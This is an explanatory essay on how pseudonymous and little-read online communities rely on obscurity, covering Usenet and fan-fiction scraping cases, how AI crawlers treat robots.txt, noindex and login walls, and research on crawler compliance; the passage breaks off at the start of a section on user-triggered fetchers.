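# Online communities that rely on obscurity, and whether AI crawlers should respect it

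## What does it mean for a community to rely on obscurity?

Many online communities post on pages that anyone could open but few outsiders find. For example, members of a support group for a stigmatized illness may post under pseudonyms on a site that has no password but doesn't appear in search results. They rely on obscurity, the protection information has when it is hard for outsiders to find, understand or link to a person.

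AI crawlers have made that protection less dependable. An AI crawler is a program that fetches web pages for training AI models or answering their users' questions, and it can follow a link to a little-read page as easily as to a popular one. Language models then make it easy to search and connect posts that a curious person would once have had to find one by one. Communities seldom have a legal right to stop this, and people disagree about whether the companies running the crawlers should avoid collecting these pages anyway. Part of the disagreement is about what kind of protection obscurity is.

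### The four factors

The working definition of obscurity comes from *The Case for Online Obscurity* (Hartzog and Stutzman, 2013), which calls information obscure online if its setting lacks at least one of four things people need to discover or comprehend it: search visibility, unprotected access, identification and clarity. Each missing factor makes the information more obscure.

Search visibility means whether a search can find a page. Readers can reach a page that searches don't find only through a link, a message or a typed address, which is why Hartzog and Stutzman treat search visibility as one of the most significant factors in obscurity. A post that only a site's own search box can find is more obscure than one that Google lists. Operators reduce search visibility with noindex, a tag for asking search engines not to list a page, and robots.txt, a public file for asking crawlers to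 stay away from some or all of a site's pages. Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary.

Access to a page is unprotected when anyone who reaches it can read it. The common way to restrict access is a login wall, which requires readers to have an account. Restrictions vary in strength. A password shared by a dozen people limits access far more than a setting that admits friends of friends. Hartzog and Stutzman also count information as less obscure when its owner could have restricted access but didn't, which weakens many communities' claim to obscurity.

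Identification is the link between the content and a particular person, which they define strictly as requiring "an irrefutable piece of information". A pseudonym removes that link, and readers who can see that it is a pseudonym also learn that the writer regards the matter as sensitive. The writer does not fully control this factor, because a friend's comment or the account's list of connections can reveal who the writer is.

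Clarity concerns what else a reader must know to make sense of the words. Someone who overhears a conversation in a restaurant may follow the sentences without knowing what they refer to. The social media scholar danah boyd, whom Hartzog and Stutzman cite, found teenagers deliberately writing messages that friends read one way and parents another.

The factors are deliberately not given fixed weights, but two cases show how they combine. An invitation-only blog that search engines cannot index is almost completely obscure, because it lacks both search visibility and unprotected access. A searchable, open Twitter account with only a first name and a blurry photo is only slightly obscure, because some readers will recognize the person, though most will not.

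### Neither secrecy nor anonymity

Information can stay obscure after hundreds of people have learned it, whereas a secret ends once it gets out. Obscurity depends on the setting in which the information sits, not on how many people know it. Anonymity covers only who is speaking. A signed blog post from 2006 that no search engine lists is obscure but not anonymous, while an unsigned post that a newspaper reprints can lose its obscurity and stay anonymous. In an earlier draft of the article, Hartzog and Stutzman called the zone of obscurity "fault-tolerant" because an observer who works out who someone is may still not understand what that person is doing or saying.

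Hartzog and Selinger (2015) argue in *Surveillance as Loss of Obscurity* that when information is hard to get or interpret, only people who think it worth the effort will pursue it. Obscurity therefore makes exposure less likely but doesn't rule it out. It discourages the mildly curious but does little against a determined enemy, and its effect depends on the searcher's tools. It also depends on who is looking, since the writer's sister may easily understand a post that a stranger would not.

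Obscurity protects information by making it hard to find, so the protection disappears when finding it becomes easy, even if no one breaks a rule. Hartzog and Selinger draw on the legal scholar Harry Surden, who argued that society leaves many interests without legal protection because practical difficulty already protects them, so removing the difficulty amounts to "a sudden regulatory shift". They also cite skeptics. Anita Allen wrote in 2011 that electronic records and search engines would soon end practical obscurity, the older offline form that the US Supreme Court recognized in 1989. Heidi Reamer Anderson argued that obscurity's defenders exaggerate the harm of exposure and undervalue its benefits. The two objections are independent, since Allen questions whether obscurity can last and Anderson questions whether it deserves defending.

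Facebook's Graph Search, introduced in 2013, was an early example of a tool that made information easier to find without changing who could see it. It let users query what other people had shared with them. Facebook's managers stressed that it respected every privacy setting and showed only what a user could already see. In *Obscurity*, Hartzog and Selinger accepted that this was accurate but argued that it missed the problem. They imagined a user who never posts about politics but occasionally likes a friend's political post. A future version of the tool might gather those likes into a profile, and the user would then appear in a search for politically minded friends without having changed any settings.

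### Do people really depend on it?

Hartzog and Stutzman claim that people may rely on obscurity more than on any other way of protecting their privacy online. They cite several studies of how people limit what others can learn about them. Some of the teenagers boyd studied expected their parents to look them up, so they built sanitized "mirror" profiles, linked these densely to one another, and kept their real conversations on other profiles under pseudonyms. Joan DiMicco and David Millen found in 2007 that more senior employees at a technology firm tended to keep sparser Facebook profiles. Airi Lampinen and colleagues found users keeping separate accounts, censoring themselves, and agreeing with friends on how widely to share a piece of news. Hartzog and Stutzman themselves studied people who ran several profiles on one site, typically to separate family, work and public life, and who disguised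 some of them with variants of their names.

People who post in a quiet corner of the internet and expect only a handful of readers are also usually right. Studies of attention online find a long tail, in which a few producers take most of the audience and the great majority have very few readers. When the expectation is wrong, boyd attributes this to two features with no good offline equivalent: anyone can search the whole space at once, and the writer cannot see who is in the audience.

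The evidence seems to support a more modest claim, that people commonly post in public while counting on not being noticed, and that doing so does not mean they have agreed to an unlimited audience. Most of these studies concern social network sites, where people largely use their own names and worry about bosses and relatives, and pseudonymous support groups are a different setting. The studies also document what people do more than how well it works. The definition of obscurity also makes the stronger claim easier to support. Because restricted access is one of the four factors, a password or privacy setting counts as a way of producing obscurity, so the category easily includes most of what people do to protect themselves.

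### An example forum

Suppose 300 people living with HIV share a support forum. Anyone can read it without an account, members use pseudonyms, and every page carries a noindex tag. One member writes that she missed four days of her antiretroviral pills when her pharmacy moved, and asks whether she needs to tell her doctor. In other threads, months apart, she has mentioned that she teaches at a primary school and takes a ferry to her clinic.

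The forum is obscure in search visibility, as long as search engines honor the tag. Anyone can access it, and since the operator could have put up a login wall and did not, that would count against the forum under Hartzog and Stutzman's reasoning. The forum is obscure in identification, though the school and the ferry make the pseudonymous poster easier to identify. It is mostly exposed in clarity, because a stranger would understand the post about the pills. The members' privacy therefore depends on two of the four factors, search visibility and identification, and changing any one of the four would change how obscure the forum is.

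Suppose a software update removes the noindex tag. The member's name still appears nowhere on the site, but people who don't have the address can now find the site by searching for a question about missed HIV medication, and some of them may live in her town.

Suppose instead that the operator adds a login wall. A stranger with the address now sees a sign-up form. This makes the forum more like the invitation-only blog, though still more open if anybody can register. The change hurts newly diagnosed people who would have read for weeks before daring to join.

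Identification is different because it also affects past posts. If the member reuses her forum pseudonym on a site that shows her real name, every post she has made under it, including those from years earlier, becomes a statement about a named teacher's health. Identification no longer requires such a slip. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) built language-model agents that matched pseudonymous accounts to real people from their writing alone, and concluded that practical obscurity no longer protects pseudonymous users.

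Reducing clarity would harm the forum more than changing any other factor. Members could write in private shorthand, as boyd's teenagers did, and outsiders would learn less from each post. But so would frightened newcomers, who are much of the reason the forum exists.

### From a post to an AI system

The post about the missed pills can reach an AI system by two routes. In the first, a crawler follows a link to the forum, perhaps from a clinic's list of resources, and requests the thread. The server sends it because there is no login wall. The noindex tag doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to search listings. The crawler's operator then saves the text in a dataset with many other pages.

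Developers filter crawled text before training on it. When OpenAI announced its training crawler, GPTBot, it said that it removed pages behind paywalls, sources known to gather personally identifiable information, and text that violated its policies, according to the trade news site PPC Land. A free forum whose members withhold their names does not fit any of those descriptions well, so such a filter would probably let its posts through. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it predicts the collected text better. Each post usually has only a slight effect on those numbers, although a model sometimes stores a passage closely enough to reproduce it.

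The second route is grounding, in which a model answers from retrieved web pages without being trained on them. For example, when a user asks a chatbot where people discuss switching HIV pharmacies, the system retrieves the thread and the model uses it to write an answer. If the member deletes her post, a program that opens the thread the next day will not find it. But the copy in the training dataset stays until somebody removes it, and a model that has already trained on it does not change.

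Companies run separate programs for these jobs. The names below come from OpenAI's documentation for site owners and PPC Land's *Anthropic clarifies what its three web crawlers do*.

| Kind of crawler | What sets it off | OpenAI | Anthropic | Where the forum post goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training crawler | The company's own schedule | GPTBot | ClaudeBot | Into a pool of possible training text |
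| Search-index crawler | The company's own schedule | OAI-SearchBot | Claude-SearchBot | Into an index that the chatbot's search feature draws on |
| User-triggered fetcher | A user's question | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User | Into the answer to that user |

Each kind of crawler reduces obscurity in a different way. A training crawler copies text out of the forum, away from the pseudonyms and small readership that gave it context. A search-index crawler can make a forum searchable again after its operator has removed it from search, if the company running the crawler does not honor noindex. A user-triggered fetcher is closest to an ordinary visitor because it acts on one person's request, but that person no longer has to find the thread, read it or work out the jargon.

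Blocking one kind of crawler does not block the others. OpenAI treats its robots.txt settings as independent, so a site can appear in ChatGPT's search results while staying out of training. If a site allows both the search and training crawlers, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes. It warns that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, because a user starts the visit. PPC Land notes that a site blocking only ClaudeBot remains open to Claude-User.

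Crawlers' purposes are also harder to separate in traffic than in documentation. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects traffic for many websites, sorts AI crawlers into training, search and user action, and labels a crawler "undeclared" when it cannot establish its purpose. According to Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026), training accounted for 52 percent of the crawler requests it classified in June 2026, and crawlers that mix search, agent use and training accounted for over 36 percent. When a mixed crawler opens the thread about the missed pills, the forum's operator cannot tell from the visit which of the three uses will be made of the post.

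## Which communities have relied on obscurity, and what happened when it failed?

The HIV forum is invented, but real communities have also posted on public pages expecting few readers, and some have lost that obscurity. The best-documented cases are Usenet users in the 1990s and fan fiction writers over the past decade. In both cases a collector copied posts that anyone could already read, and the writers could not take the copies back. Some fan writers then locked or withdrew their work. Cases in which machine collection led to a particular person being outed or harassed are much harder to find, although many members fear this.

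### Usenet

Usenet is a system of public discussion groups, called newsgroups, that is older than the web. Anyone could read the groups, which ranged from general subjects to very narrow ones. Part of a poster's protection came from a shortage of disk space. Messages arrived faster than most servers could store them, so operators routinely deleted old ones, and a person who wrote about a divorce or a diagnosis could expect the message to disappear before long.

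Deja News, a company in Austin, Texas, began keeping newsgroup messages in 1995 and built a search engine for them. After just over two years it held more than 109 million posts from over 20,000 groups, according to The Austin Chronicle's *The Post Man Always Saves Twice* (1997). Users could search for a subject or list every group in which a particular person had posted. Of Hartzog and Stutzman's four factors, the company increased search visibility, which also made people easier to identify. A man's questions about software and his questions about his drinking, which once had different readers, could now appear on one screen.

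Amy Bruckman, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Laboratory, worried that most Usenet users did not know Deja News existed. They kept writing for the audience they had always had. Deja News responded to privacy complaints by offering not to archive any message with the line "X-No-Archive: yes" in its header. This opt-out helped people who had heard of it, but it did not cover messages they had already posted without the line.

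Some people at the time were unsympathetic, arguing that privacy comes from keeping information private in the first place and that limiting access afterward is mostly for show. Usenet posts had also never been quite as short-lived as they seemed. Universities kept backup tapes with messages going back years, and Steve Madere of Deja News said that the National Security Agency already had a searchable copy. But Deja News let an employer or a former husband look someone up, which they could not do with the tapes or the agency's copy.

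In 2001, Information Today, a publisher for librarians, wrote that the Deja News archive had transformed Usenet from "an ephemeral cocktail party" into a lasting record. Google's *Award-Winning Search Engine Launches Beta Version of Usenet Newsgroup* (2001) announced that the company had bought the archive and would make more than 500 million messages searchable. Privacy International's *Google buys Deja News' Usenet archive* reports that Google also took in other collections going back to 1981, so posts written up to fourteen years before Deja News existed became searchable.

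Some of the obscurity later came back, more or less by neglect, when Google folded Usenet search into its main product and withdrew the advanced search that had made it easy to find a particular person's old messages. Europeans can also ask Google to remove results from searches for their names. Privacy International does not want the archive gone, because it regards the messages as an important social record of the early internet, but it thinks their historical value has to be balanced against the posters' privacy.

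None of these accounts identifies anyone the archive harmed. They show that a great many people became far easier to look up than they had reason to expect, but it is unknown how often anyone looked them up or what happened as a result.

### What fans expect from an open archive

Fan fiction writers use characters and settings from existing books, films and games in new stories, which they share for free. Many of the stories are about same-sex couples, and some are explicit. Dym and Fiesler (2020), in *Ethical and privacy considerations for research using online fandom data*, compare online fandom to a speakeasy in a back alley, which anyone could enter if they knew where to look. But an online visit leaves data behind, and visitors can't see who else is there.

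They interviewed 25 fans, 21 of them LGBTQ, and then surveyed 4,117 adults who read or write fan fiction, recruiting them on Tumblr and Twitter. Fewer than 10 percent said they used their real name in fandom. Respondents reported sharing the following privacy concerns.

| Concern | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| People in my real life learning what I read, write or share | 34.5 percent |
| Other fans learning my real name or identity | 22 percent |
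| People in my real life learning that I am a fan | 18 percent |
| Exposure of another identity, such as sexual orientation or gender identity | 14 percent |
| No privacy concerns | 6.7 percent |
| Some other concern | Under 5 percent |

Of the 3,985 people who answered, 235 (5.9 percent) said they had personally experienced a privacy violation in fandom, far fewer than feared one. Pseudonyms and discretion may be protecting people, or people may worry more than they need to, but the survey data are not enough to determine which.

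People, not crawlers, caused the incidents that the interviewees described. A local newspaper outed one interviewee's friend by printing a photo of her kissing her girlfriend, without asking either woman. Another interviewee recalled a university course that put fan stories on its syllabus without telling the writers, who then received comments from students unfamiliar with the community's norms. Participants tended to worry less about how a study or article would use their posts than about how other fans would treat them afterward. Those who wrote about troubling subjects often reported anonymous abuse, threats and doxxing (publishing someone's identifying details).

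Most fans wanted credit under their pseudonym, 90 percent when other fans reused their work and 60 percent when researchers did. They were more comfortable with academic research than with journalism, and with statistics than with quotation. Dym and Fiesler attribute much of this to a fear of amplification, meaning that a post reaches an audience it was never meant for. Quotation carries that risk. They cite a study of medical research articles in which 72 percent quoted a tweet, and the quotations could be traced to the user 84 percent of the time.

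Few respondents mentioned companies, though how private firms might use the data was the most common answer among the few who named some other concern. The survey predates ChatGPT, so it is good evidence of which readers fans expected but weak evidence of what they think about AI crawlers.

Fiesler and a co-author had asked Twitter users related questions in July 2016, through a marketplace for small paid tasks. Of the 268 respondents who mainly used public accounts, 61 percent had not known that researchers study tweets, and 65 percent thought researchers should not be able to do so without permission. Yet 53 percent said they would agree if a researcher asked, and only 14 percent said they would refuse outright.

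Their answers also depended heavily on how the research was done. About 21 percent were uncomfortable with having their tweet analyzed among millions of others, compared with 47 percent if it was one of a few dozen. If only a computer program read the tweet, 17 percent were uncomfortable, compared with 37 percent if a person did. AI developers may find this reassuring, since a training crawler collects in bulk and nobody reads most of what it gathers. But two-thirds were uncomfortable if nobody told them about the research, 64 percent if it included a tweet they had deleted, and nearly half if it covered their entire Twitter history. Training on crawled text can involve all of these. The respondents were also thinking about university research, years before they could have encountered a commercial product that answers questions from people's posts.

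### Archive of Our Own and Common Crawl

Fans run Archive of Our Own, the largest fan fiction site, through a nonprofit called the Organization for Transformative Works. Its public stories are not very obscure by the four factors, since anyone can read them without an account and the organization doesn't object to Google listing them. Writers rely on their pseudonyms, on slang and in-jokes that put outsiders off, and on most outsiders' lack of interest.

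Fans' slang pointed to the use of fan fiction in AI training. An AI writing tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3 produced detailed text about the Omegaverse, an erotic trope with its own vocabulary that circulates mainly among fans. Allard School of Law's *AO3 vs AI* recounts that people concluded developers had scraped sites like Archive of Our Own. This evidence was strong but not conclusive, because some published novels use the same vocabulary. But the Organization for Transformative Works' *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive* confirmed that data from the site was in Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages on which many developers train their models.

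In December 2022 the organization added code asking Common Crawl not to collect from the site again. It also limits how fast visitors can request pages, with no exceptions for researchers or dataset builders, and watches its traffic for signs of mass collection. It did not try to block all automated collection, because search engines, academic researchers and fans backing up their stories often use the same techniques as AI crawlers, and it considers their uses legitimate. It told writers that it could not remove their stories from existing datasets. Its only advice was to restrict stories to registered users, which would stop some but not all large-scale collection.

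Many writers learned of this only afterward. One wrote in Gizmodo that until fairly recently she had not realized her stories had been copied from the archive, which by then held over 11 million works. *FICSIM* (Johnson, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which presents a fan fiction dataset built only from stories whose authors had agreed to their use, also reports dismay among fans at the news about Common Crawl.

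Some members were also angry at the archive itself. In the comments under the Organization for Transformative Works statement, several members thanked it for the explanation, but others objected that the site would still accept AI-generated stories, or that the chair of its legal committee had spoken too warmly about AI in an interview. One argued that letting writers opt out was no substitute for asking them, because many do not know about the collection and some have died. Another said they were withdrawing their support. People who comment on such a post probably feel more strongly than most members do. Still, some members trusted the archive less because of the collection, even though the archive had not invited Common Crawl and had asked the crawler to stop.

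### The 2025 dataset

In April 2025 fans found a much more visible copy of their work, which a user called nyuuzyou had posted on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. nyuuzyou's *Dataset Card for Archive of Our Own (AO3)* describes going through the site's ID numbers from 1 to 63,200,000 and saving about 12.6 million public works. Each entry contained the full text, the title, the publication date, the writer's username, and the tags for characters, relationships and content warnings.

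This was apparently the work of one person. In the post announcing the dataset, nyuuzyou called it the most expensive one yet and thanked 100 followers.

Fanlore's *Theft of Fanworks Perpetrated by nyuuzyou*, an entry in a fan-maintained wiki, gives the sequence of events. PaperDemon, an art and writing site, broke the news on April 15. It was one of seven sites from which nyuuzyou had collected material, and it counted 49,382 of its artworks and 2,950 of its written pieces in the collection. By April 23, takedown notices under US copyright law had forced all the datasets off Hugging Face, at least temporarily, but nyuuzyou had by then also uploaded them to ModelScope, a Chinese platform, and to a personal website based in Russia. The files disappeared from ModelScope within hours but stayed on the personal website. The Hugging Face page lists 2,244 downloads in a single month, and taking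 down the original does not remove copies that people have already saved.

The Verge's *Fanfiction writers battle AI, one scrape at a time* reports that hundreds of people posted furious reactions on the archive's Reddit community, and that the owner of a Tumblr account built a search engine so writers could check whether the dataset contained their usernames. The tool also showed how quickly someone could turn compressed files into a way of looking people up.

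Some users suggested reporting the foreign hosts to the Chinese and Russian governments for carrying LGBTQ and pornographic material. That might have gotten the files removed, but it was riskier than leaving them up because it would have pointed two hostile governments to a list of the usernames behind the stories.

The collection also had defenders, some of whom called it "pro-information". One Hugging Face user argued that the archive had no standing to demand removal because it did not own the stories. He conceded that individual writers could, but claimed that the dataset was fair use in any case. Another thought that the protesters had picked the wrong target, since they were punishing people who shared data openly while large AI companies kept theirs secret. The case is so well documented because nyuuzyou published everything, which let writers check for their names. When a company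 collects the same stories for its own use, nobody outside can search the result.

In the 2025 case, one person copied millions of stories with their writers' usernames attached, and the writers could not get every copy back. The fear that a parent or employer would find someone through the dataset is plausible, but no such case has been documented. Usernames alone would expose few people if, as in Dym and Fiesler's survey, fewer than one in ten fans use their real names. Writers would be more exposed if they had reused their usernames elsewhere, or if an agent like those of Lermen and colleagues could match their style to other writing.

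### Bluesky and Mastodon

Users of a general social network have a weaker claim to obscurity. In 2024 Daniel van Strien, a machine learning librarian at Hugging Face, turned a million Bluesky posts into a dataset for training AI models. The project's description, quoted in *Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web*, suggested uses such as testing language models and studying how people reply to one another. It ruled out others, including impersonation and "extracting personal information about users". Such a rule protects people only if everyone who downloads the posts follows it. Many people on Bluesky post to be noticed, so the natural objection is more to someone putting their posts to a new use without asking than to new readers finding them.

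Mastodon is closer to the communities discussed so far. It is a network of independently run servers, each with its own rules and often a small membership. Operators can cut their server's ties with other servers, and often do so over moderation or security. But when members talk to people on other servers, those servers may keep copies of their posts, so how long a post lasts can depend on an operator the writer has never dealt with.

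For *Fedivertex*, Damie and Cyffers (2025) crawled Mastodon and six similar networks every week for 14 weeks to map how their servers connect. They stored no messages, took only data that was open without an account, and obeyed each server's robots.txt. They also skipped anyone whose profile carried the tag #NOBOT, an informal request for bots to stay away. This shows that a collector can learn a community's customs before collecting. Following those customs was relatively easy for them, though, because they needed only the links between servers, whereas the operator of a training crawler wants the text itself.

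### Harms shown and harms feared

Withdrawal is the easiest harm to document. According to Fanlore, nyuuzyou reportedly collected every unlocked story in the range, and many writers responded by locking theirs so that only people with accounts could read them. Other fan writers had already taken stories down or deliberately written explicit ones to spoil the training data, according to research reviewed in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (Taylor, Mire and colleagues, 2026).

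Taylor and colleagues interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States between March and May 2024, about half of them active in fan communities. One had stopped posting art online and now showed it only "person to person". The same artist worried that Microsoft might be collecting pictures from a forgotten 2013 blog, and would not have trusted an opt-out because there was no way to check that companies respected it. Another had seen writers ask at the top of their stories that people not scrape them, but doubted that this would stop anyone.

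The sample is small, and most of the artists in it disliked generative AI, although the recruitment notice asked for positive as well as negative attitudes. The one artist who stopped posting did so partly because of AI and partly because they feared that a fast-fashion brand would steal their designs. Most of the group's objections concerned consent, credit and the livelihoods of other artists. The artists called AI training "theft" or "stealing", and only the one who had stopped posting called it an "invasion of privacy".

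Lost income is a different kind of harm. *Precarity and Solidarity* (2024), drawing on a survey of 137 professional fiction writers, concludes that generative AI worsens most aspects of careers that were already precarious. Queer and disabled writers were heavily overrepresented among the respondents, so the survey concerns some of the same groups. But people who publish for a living want to be found, and login walls and noindex tags would reduce their readership. Their case for restraint is about pay and consent, so it would be misleading to count their losses as failures of obscurity.

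When writers withdraw, the people who lose most may be readers nobody has counted. An artist in Taylor and colleagues' study said she came to understand she was queer through fan fiction and fan art. One of Dym and Fiesler's interviewees, who grew up on a small island where people did not talk about homosexuality, called fandom an outlet. Someone in that position today can still make an account, but they first have to know there is something behind the login wall.

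Members of these communities have also been outed and harassed, but by a newspaper and by other fans. No case described here links either harm to an AI crawler or a training dataset. Such a link could go unnoticed, though, because someone who exposes a pseudonymous writer seldom has to explain how they found her. If an abusive former partner used a chatbot to help identify a member of the HIV forum, for example, she would see only the result.

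### Communities that left no record

The communities in these cases had unusual resources. Archive of Our Own has a legal committee, volunteers who monitor its traffic, and members who write detailed wiki entries about their grievances. Usenet was big enough for newspapers to cover. A support group with 300 members and one unpaid operator has none of this. If its operator noticed a crawler copying the threads and shut the site down, the only public evidence would be a dead web address. No public list exists of forums that closed for this reason, so nobody knows how many have.

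Groups that hide instead of closing are nearly as hard to study. Some move to private chats or become invitation-only, and the better they hide, the less outsiders can learn about why they left. The groups with the most to lose, such as patients, abuse survivors and people without legal immigration status, probably have the strongest reasons to leave quietly.

The surveys also miss these people. Dym and Fiesler recruited on Tumblr and Twitter, so a fan who had deleted her accounts after being outed would not have seen the invitation, and the 5.9 percent who reported a violation may be an undercount. But a survey about privacy may attract people who have had privacy problems, which would raise the figure. The size of both effects is unknown. The figure is best read as a rough estimate for adults who were still taking part in public fandom, and it is very weak evidence about patients on a small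 forum.

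## What do robots.txt, noindex and login walls stop, and do AI crawlers obey them?

Most of the protections that obscure communities use are requests. Operators use robots.txt to ask crawlers not to fetch pages, and noindex to ask search engines not to list them. Archive of Our Own, for example, could ask Common Crawl to stay away but could not force it to. Only a login wall keeps text from a crawler whose owner ignores these requests.

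In tests, the training crawlers of most large AI companies have obeyed robots.txt. User-triggered fetchers, which open a page in response to a chatbot user's prompt, often do not, and OpenAI, Perplexity and Google publicly acknowledge this. Robots.txt, noindex and login walls do not remove copies that someone has already made.

### How robots.txt works

An operator puts robots.txt at the top level of a site, where anybody can read it. A cooperative crawler requests this file before it fetches any pages and looks for the rules that apply to it. *A Survey of Web Content Control for Generative AI* (2024) describes these rules as allow and disallow lines for particular paths, sorted into groups for particular crawlers. Each crawler goes by a name, its user agent, which it sends with every request. The operator of the HIV forum might write this file:

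```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /threads/
Allow: /threads/house-rules
```

The top group covers the training crawlers of OpenAI and Anthropic. "Disallow: /" applies to the whole site because every path begins with a slash. The asterisk covers any crawler that the file doesn't name, including Google's. Those crawlers should stay out of the threads but may read the house rules. Both lines in that group match the address of the house rules, but under RFC 9309, the internet standard for robots.txt, the longer match applies regardless of the order of the lines.

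RFC 9309, the robots.txt standard, was published in 2022, almost three decades after sites began using the file, and it includes no means of enforcement. Crawlers also supply their own names, so one can use another's name or identify itself as an ordinary browser. OpenAI publishes its crawlers' network addresses, so site operators can check whether a visitor calling itself GPTBot is genuine. This helps detect impostors, but not crawlers that give no recognizable name.

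Because robots.txt is public, it can also draw attention to what an operator wants to hide. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the format with a file that disallows a directory named /secret/. Anyone who opens that file learns that the directory exists. If the forum kept its most sensitive threads under /newly-diagnosed/ and disallowed that path, a visitor who read the file would know where to look. A rule covering the whole site does not reveal its layout.

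### How noindex works

noindex works one page at a time. The operator puts the tag in the page's code or sends the same instruction in the server's response. A search engine's crawler has to request the page in order to find the tag, so it downloads the whole thread, reads the tag, and then leaves the thread out of the search results. The tag keeps a page off a list, but the crawler has already received the text. This too depends on goodwill, though the survey of web content controls reports that the major search engines generally respect such instructions.

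An operator who uses both robots.txt and noindex can easily make the first defeat the second. The file above keeps Google's crawler out of the threads, so the crawler never sees their noindex tags. If a clinic's website links to a thread, Google can still learn the address and list it without any of the text. Similarly, OpenAI says that a site that blocks its search crawler won't appear in ChatGPT's search answers but can still appear as a navigational link. For an HIV forum, the address alone may reveal that the forum exists. The operator would do better to delete the group with the asterisk so that search crawlers can read the tags.

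Noindex covers only search listings, so a company can train on a noindexed thread without disregarding the tag. Site owners can use other tags to refuse AI training, but Liu and colleagues found the main one on 17 of the 10,000 most popular sites.

The noindex tag may still keep a thread out of some chatbots' answers. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, built 20 websites that gave each visiting crawler different details, such as a different hometown for the same person, and then asked 18 chatbots about the sites. If a chatbot kept giving details that only one crawler had received, that crawler's copy had probably reached the chatbot. Chatbots often repeated details that only search engines' crawlers had seen. A thread missing from a search engine's index would presumably also be missing from answers that rely on that index, but Seiden and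 colleagues set out to test robots.txt and taking a site offline, not noindex.

### How login walls work

A login wall does not depend on the crawler's cooperation. If a request doesn't come from a logged-in account, the server sends a sign-up page instead of the thread, even if the crawler ignores robots.txt.

A login wall keeps crawlers out only if the server checks for a login before sending the text. Some sites send the full text to every visitor and use a script in the browser to hide it until they log in or pay. A program that reads the response without running the script gets everything. An operator can check for this by opening a thread while logged out and looking for the posts in the page's source code.

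Open registration also weakens a login wall, because anyone who wants to copy the threads can create an account. The wall still helps the operator, who can see when one account opens a thousand threads in an hour and close that account.

Members who use AI browsers are a larger gap. These browsers have an assistant that can read and act on pages, and they work from inside the member's own account. If the member who missed her pills asks one to summarize the replies, it opens the thread as her, and the operator would see only a member reading it. TollBit, a company that monitors bots for publishers and helps them license their content, warned in 2025 that sites cannot easily recognize these visits. According to TollBit's *State of the AI Bots*, AI browsers appear in a site's logs as Chrome, load pages and ads, and solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep bots out.

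Members can take text out without a special browser, for example by pasting a reply into a chatbot to ask whether the advice is safe, or by sending a screenshot to a friend. The login wall has no effect on where the text goes after that.

A login wall also gives the operator an email address for every reader, including those who never post. Before, people could read the forum without leaving any details. If somebody broke into the database, the list of readers could do more harm than the threads.

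### The controls on the example forum

The forum currently has a noindex tag on every page and nothing else. The table compares that arrangement with the alternatives.

| Control | Search engines | Training crawlers | User-triggered fetchers | Members who copy a thread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| noindex on every page | Read the threads but leave them out of results | No effect | No effect once the program has the address | No effect |
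| robots.txt refusing all crawlers | Stay out, never see the noindex tags, and may list bare addresses | Stay out if their owners honor the file | Some stay out and others open the thread | No effect |
| Login wall | Get the sign-up page | Get the sign-up page | Get the sign-up page | No effect |

Without a login wall, the most sensible arrangement is probably to keep noindex, disallow AI crawlers by name in robots.txt, and let search crawlers in so they can see the noindex tags. Some companies complicate this by using one crawler for both search and training. Liu and colleagues explain that, for Google and Apple, an operator can allow the crawler and still opt out of training by disallowing Google-Extended or Applebot-Extended. These names are settings that the companies check for in robots.txt, not actual crawlers.

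### Who can set these controls

Many people who post online cannot set any of these controls, because someone else runs the site. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists, who have a strong interest in keeping crawlers out, and found that 59 percent had never heard of robots.txt. Once they knew what it did, 75 percent wanted to use it against AI crawlers. Among the 38 who ran a personal website and already knew about the file, 27 had not used it there, most often because they did not know how. Nine said they had no control over the file.

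The researchers then examined 1,182 artists' websites. More than 78 percent were on one of eight hosting services, and only one of these, the paid version of Wix, let customers edit robots.txt directly. None of the artists on it had done so. Squarespace offered a single button for refusing AI crawlers, and 49 of the 293 artists using it (17 percent) had turned it on.

Even among popular sites, few fully disallow AI crawlers in robots.txt. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that, of the top one million websites in August and September 2025, 10.6 percent fully disallowed GPTBot and 9.1 percent ClaudeBot, but only 6.5 percent disallowed ChatGPT-User, OpenAI's user-triggered fetcher.

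Most of the artists wanted to refuse but had not, so a developer who finds no rule in robots.txt learns very little about what the people on the site want. Treating the missing rule as permission is therefore risky. Patients on a small forum are probably in a similar position to the artists, since they depend on whatever the forum's software and its volunteer operator provide.

### Training crawlers mostly obey

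Liu and colleagues also tested whether crawlers obey robots.txt. They set up two websites with text and images. One site's robots.txt used an asterisk to disallow all crawlers, and the other's disallowed AI crawlers by name. They linked to both sites from pages they controlled and recorded every request from September 2024 to March 2025.

Nine AI crawlers visited without being asked to. Seven read robots.txt and obeyed it: GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot from OpenAI, Anthropic's ClaudeBot, Common Crawl's CCBot, Meta-ExternalAgent, Amazonbot and Applebot. Bytespider, from TikTok's owner, ByteDance, read the file and ignored it. ChatGPT-User visited once and did not request the file. The visit puzzled the researchers because nobody had asked ChatGPT to make it.

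This is fairly good evidence that most large developers' training crawlers do what their owners promise, so a line in robots.txt is worth writing. It is weaker evidence about training crawlers in general, because most of the 24 AI crawlers on the researchers' list never visited, and the researchers could identify only crawlers that announced themselves. A company that collected pages under a browser's name would have looked like an ordinary reader. Seiden and colleagues found that many chatbots' fetching programs do this, some switching among several names. They also cite earlier work in which some scrapers obeyed certain kinds of rules in robots.txt but not others.

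A site's owner also cannot verify how a company uses pages its crawler was allowed to collect. Liu and colleagues note, for example, that owners cannot check a company's claim that pages collected for search do not go into training.

### Programs that fetch for a user

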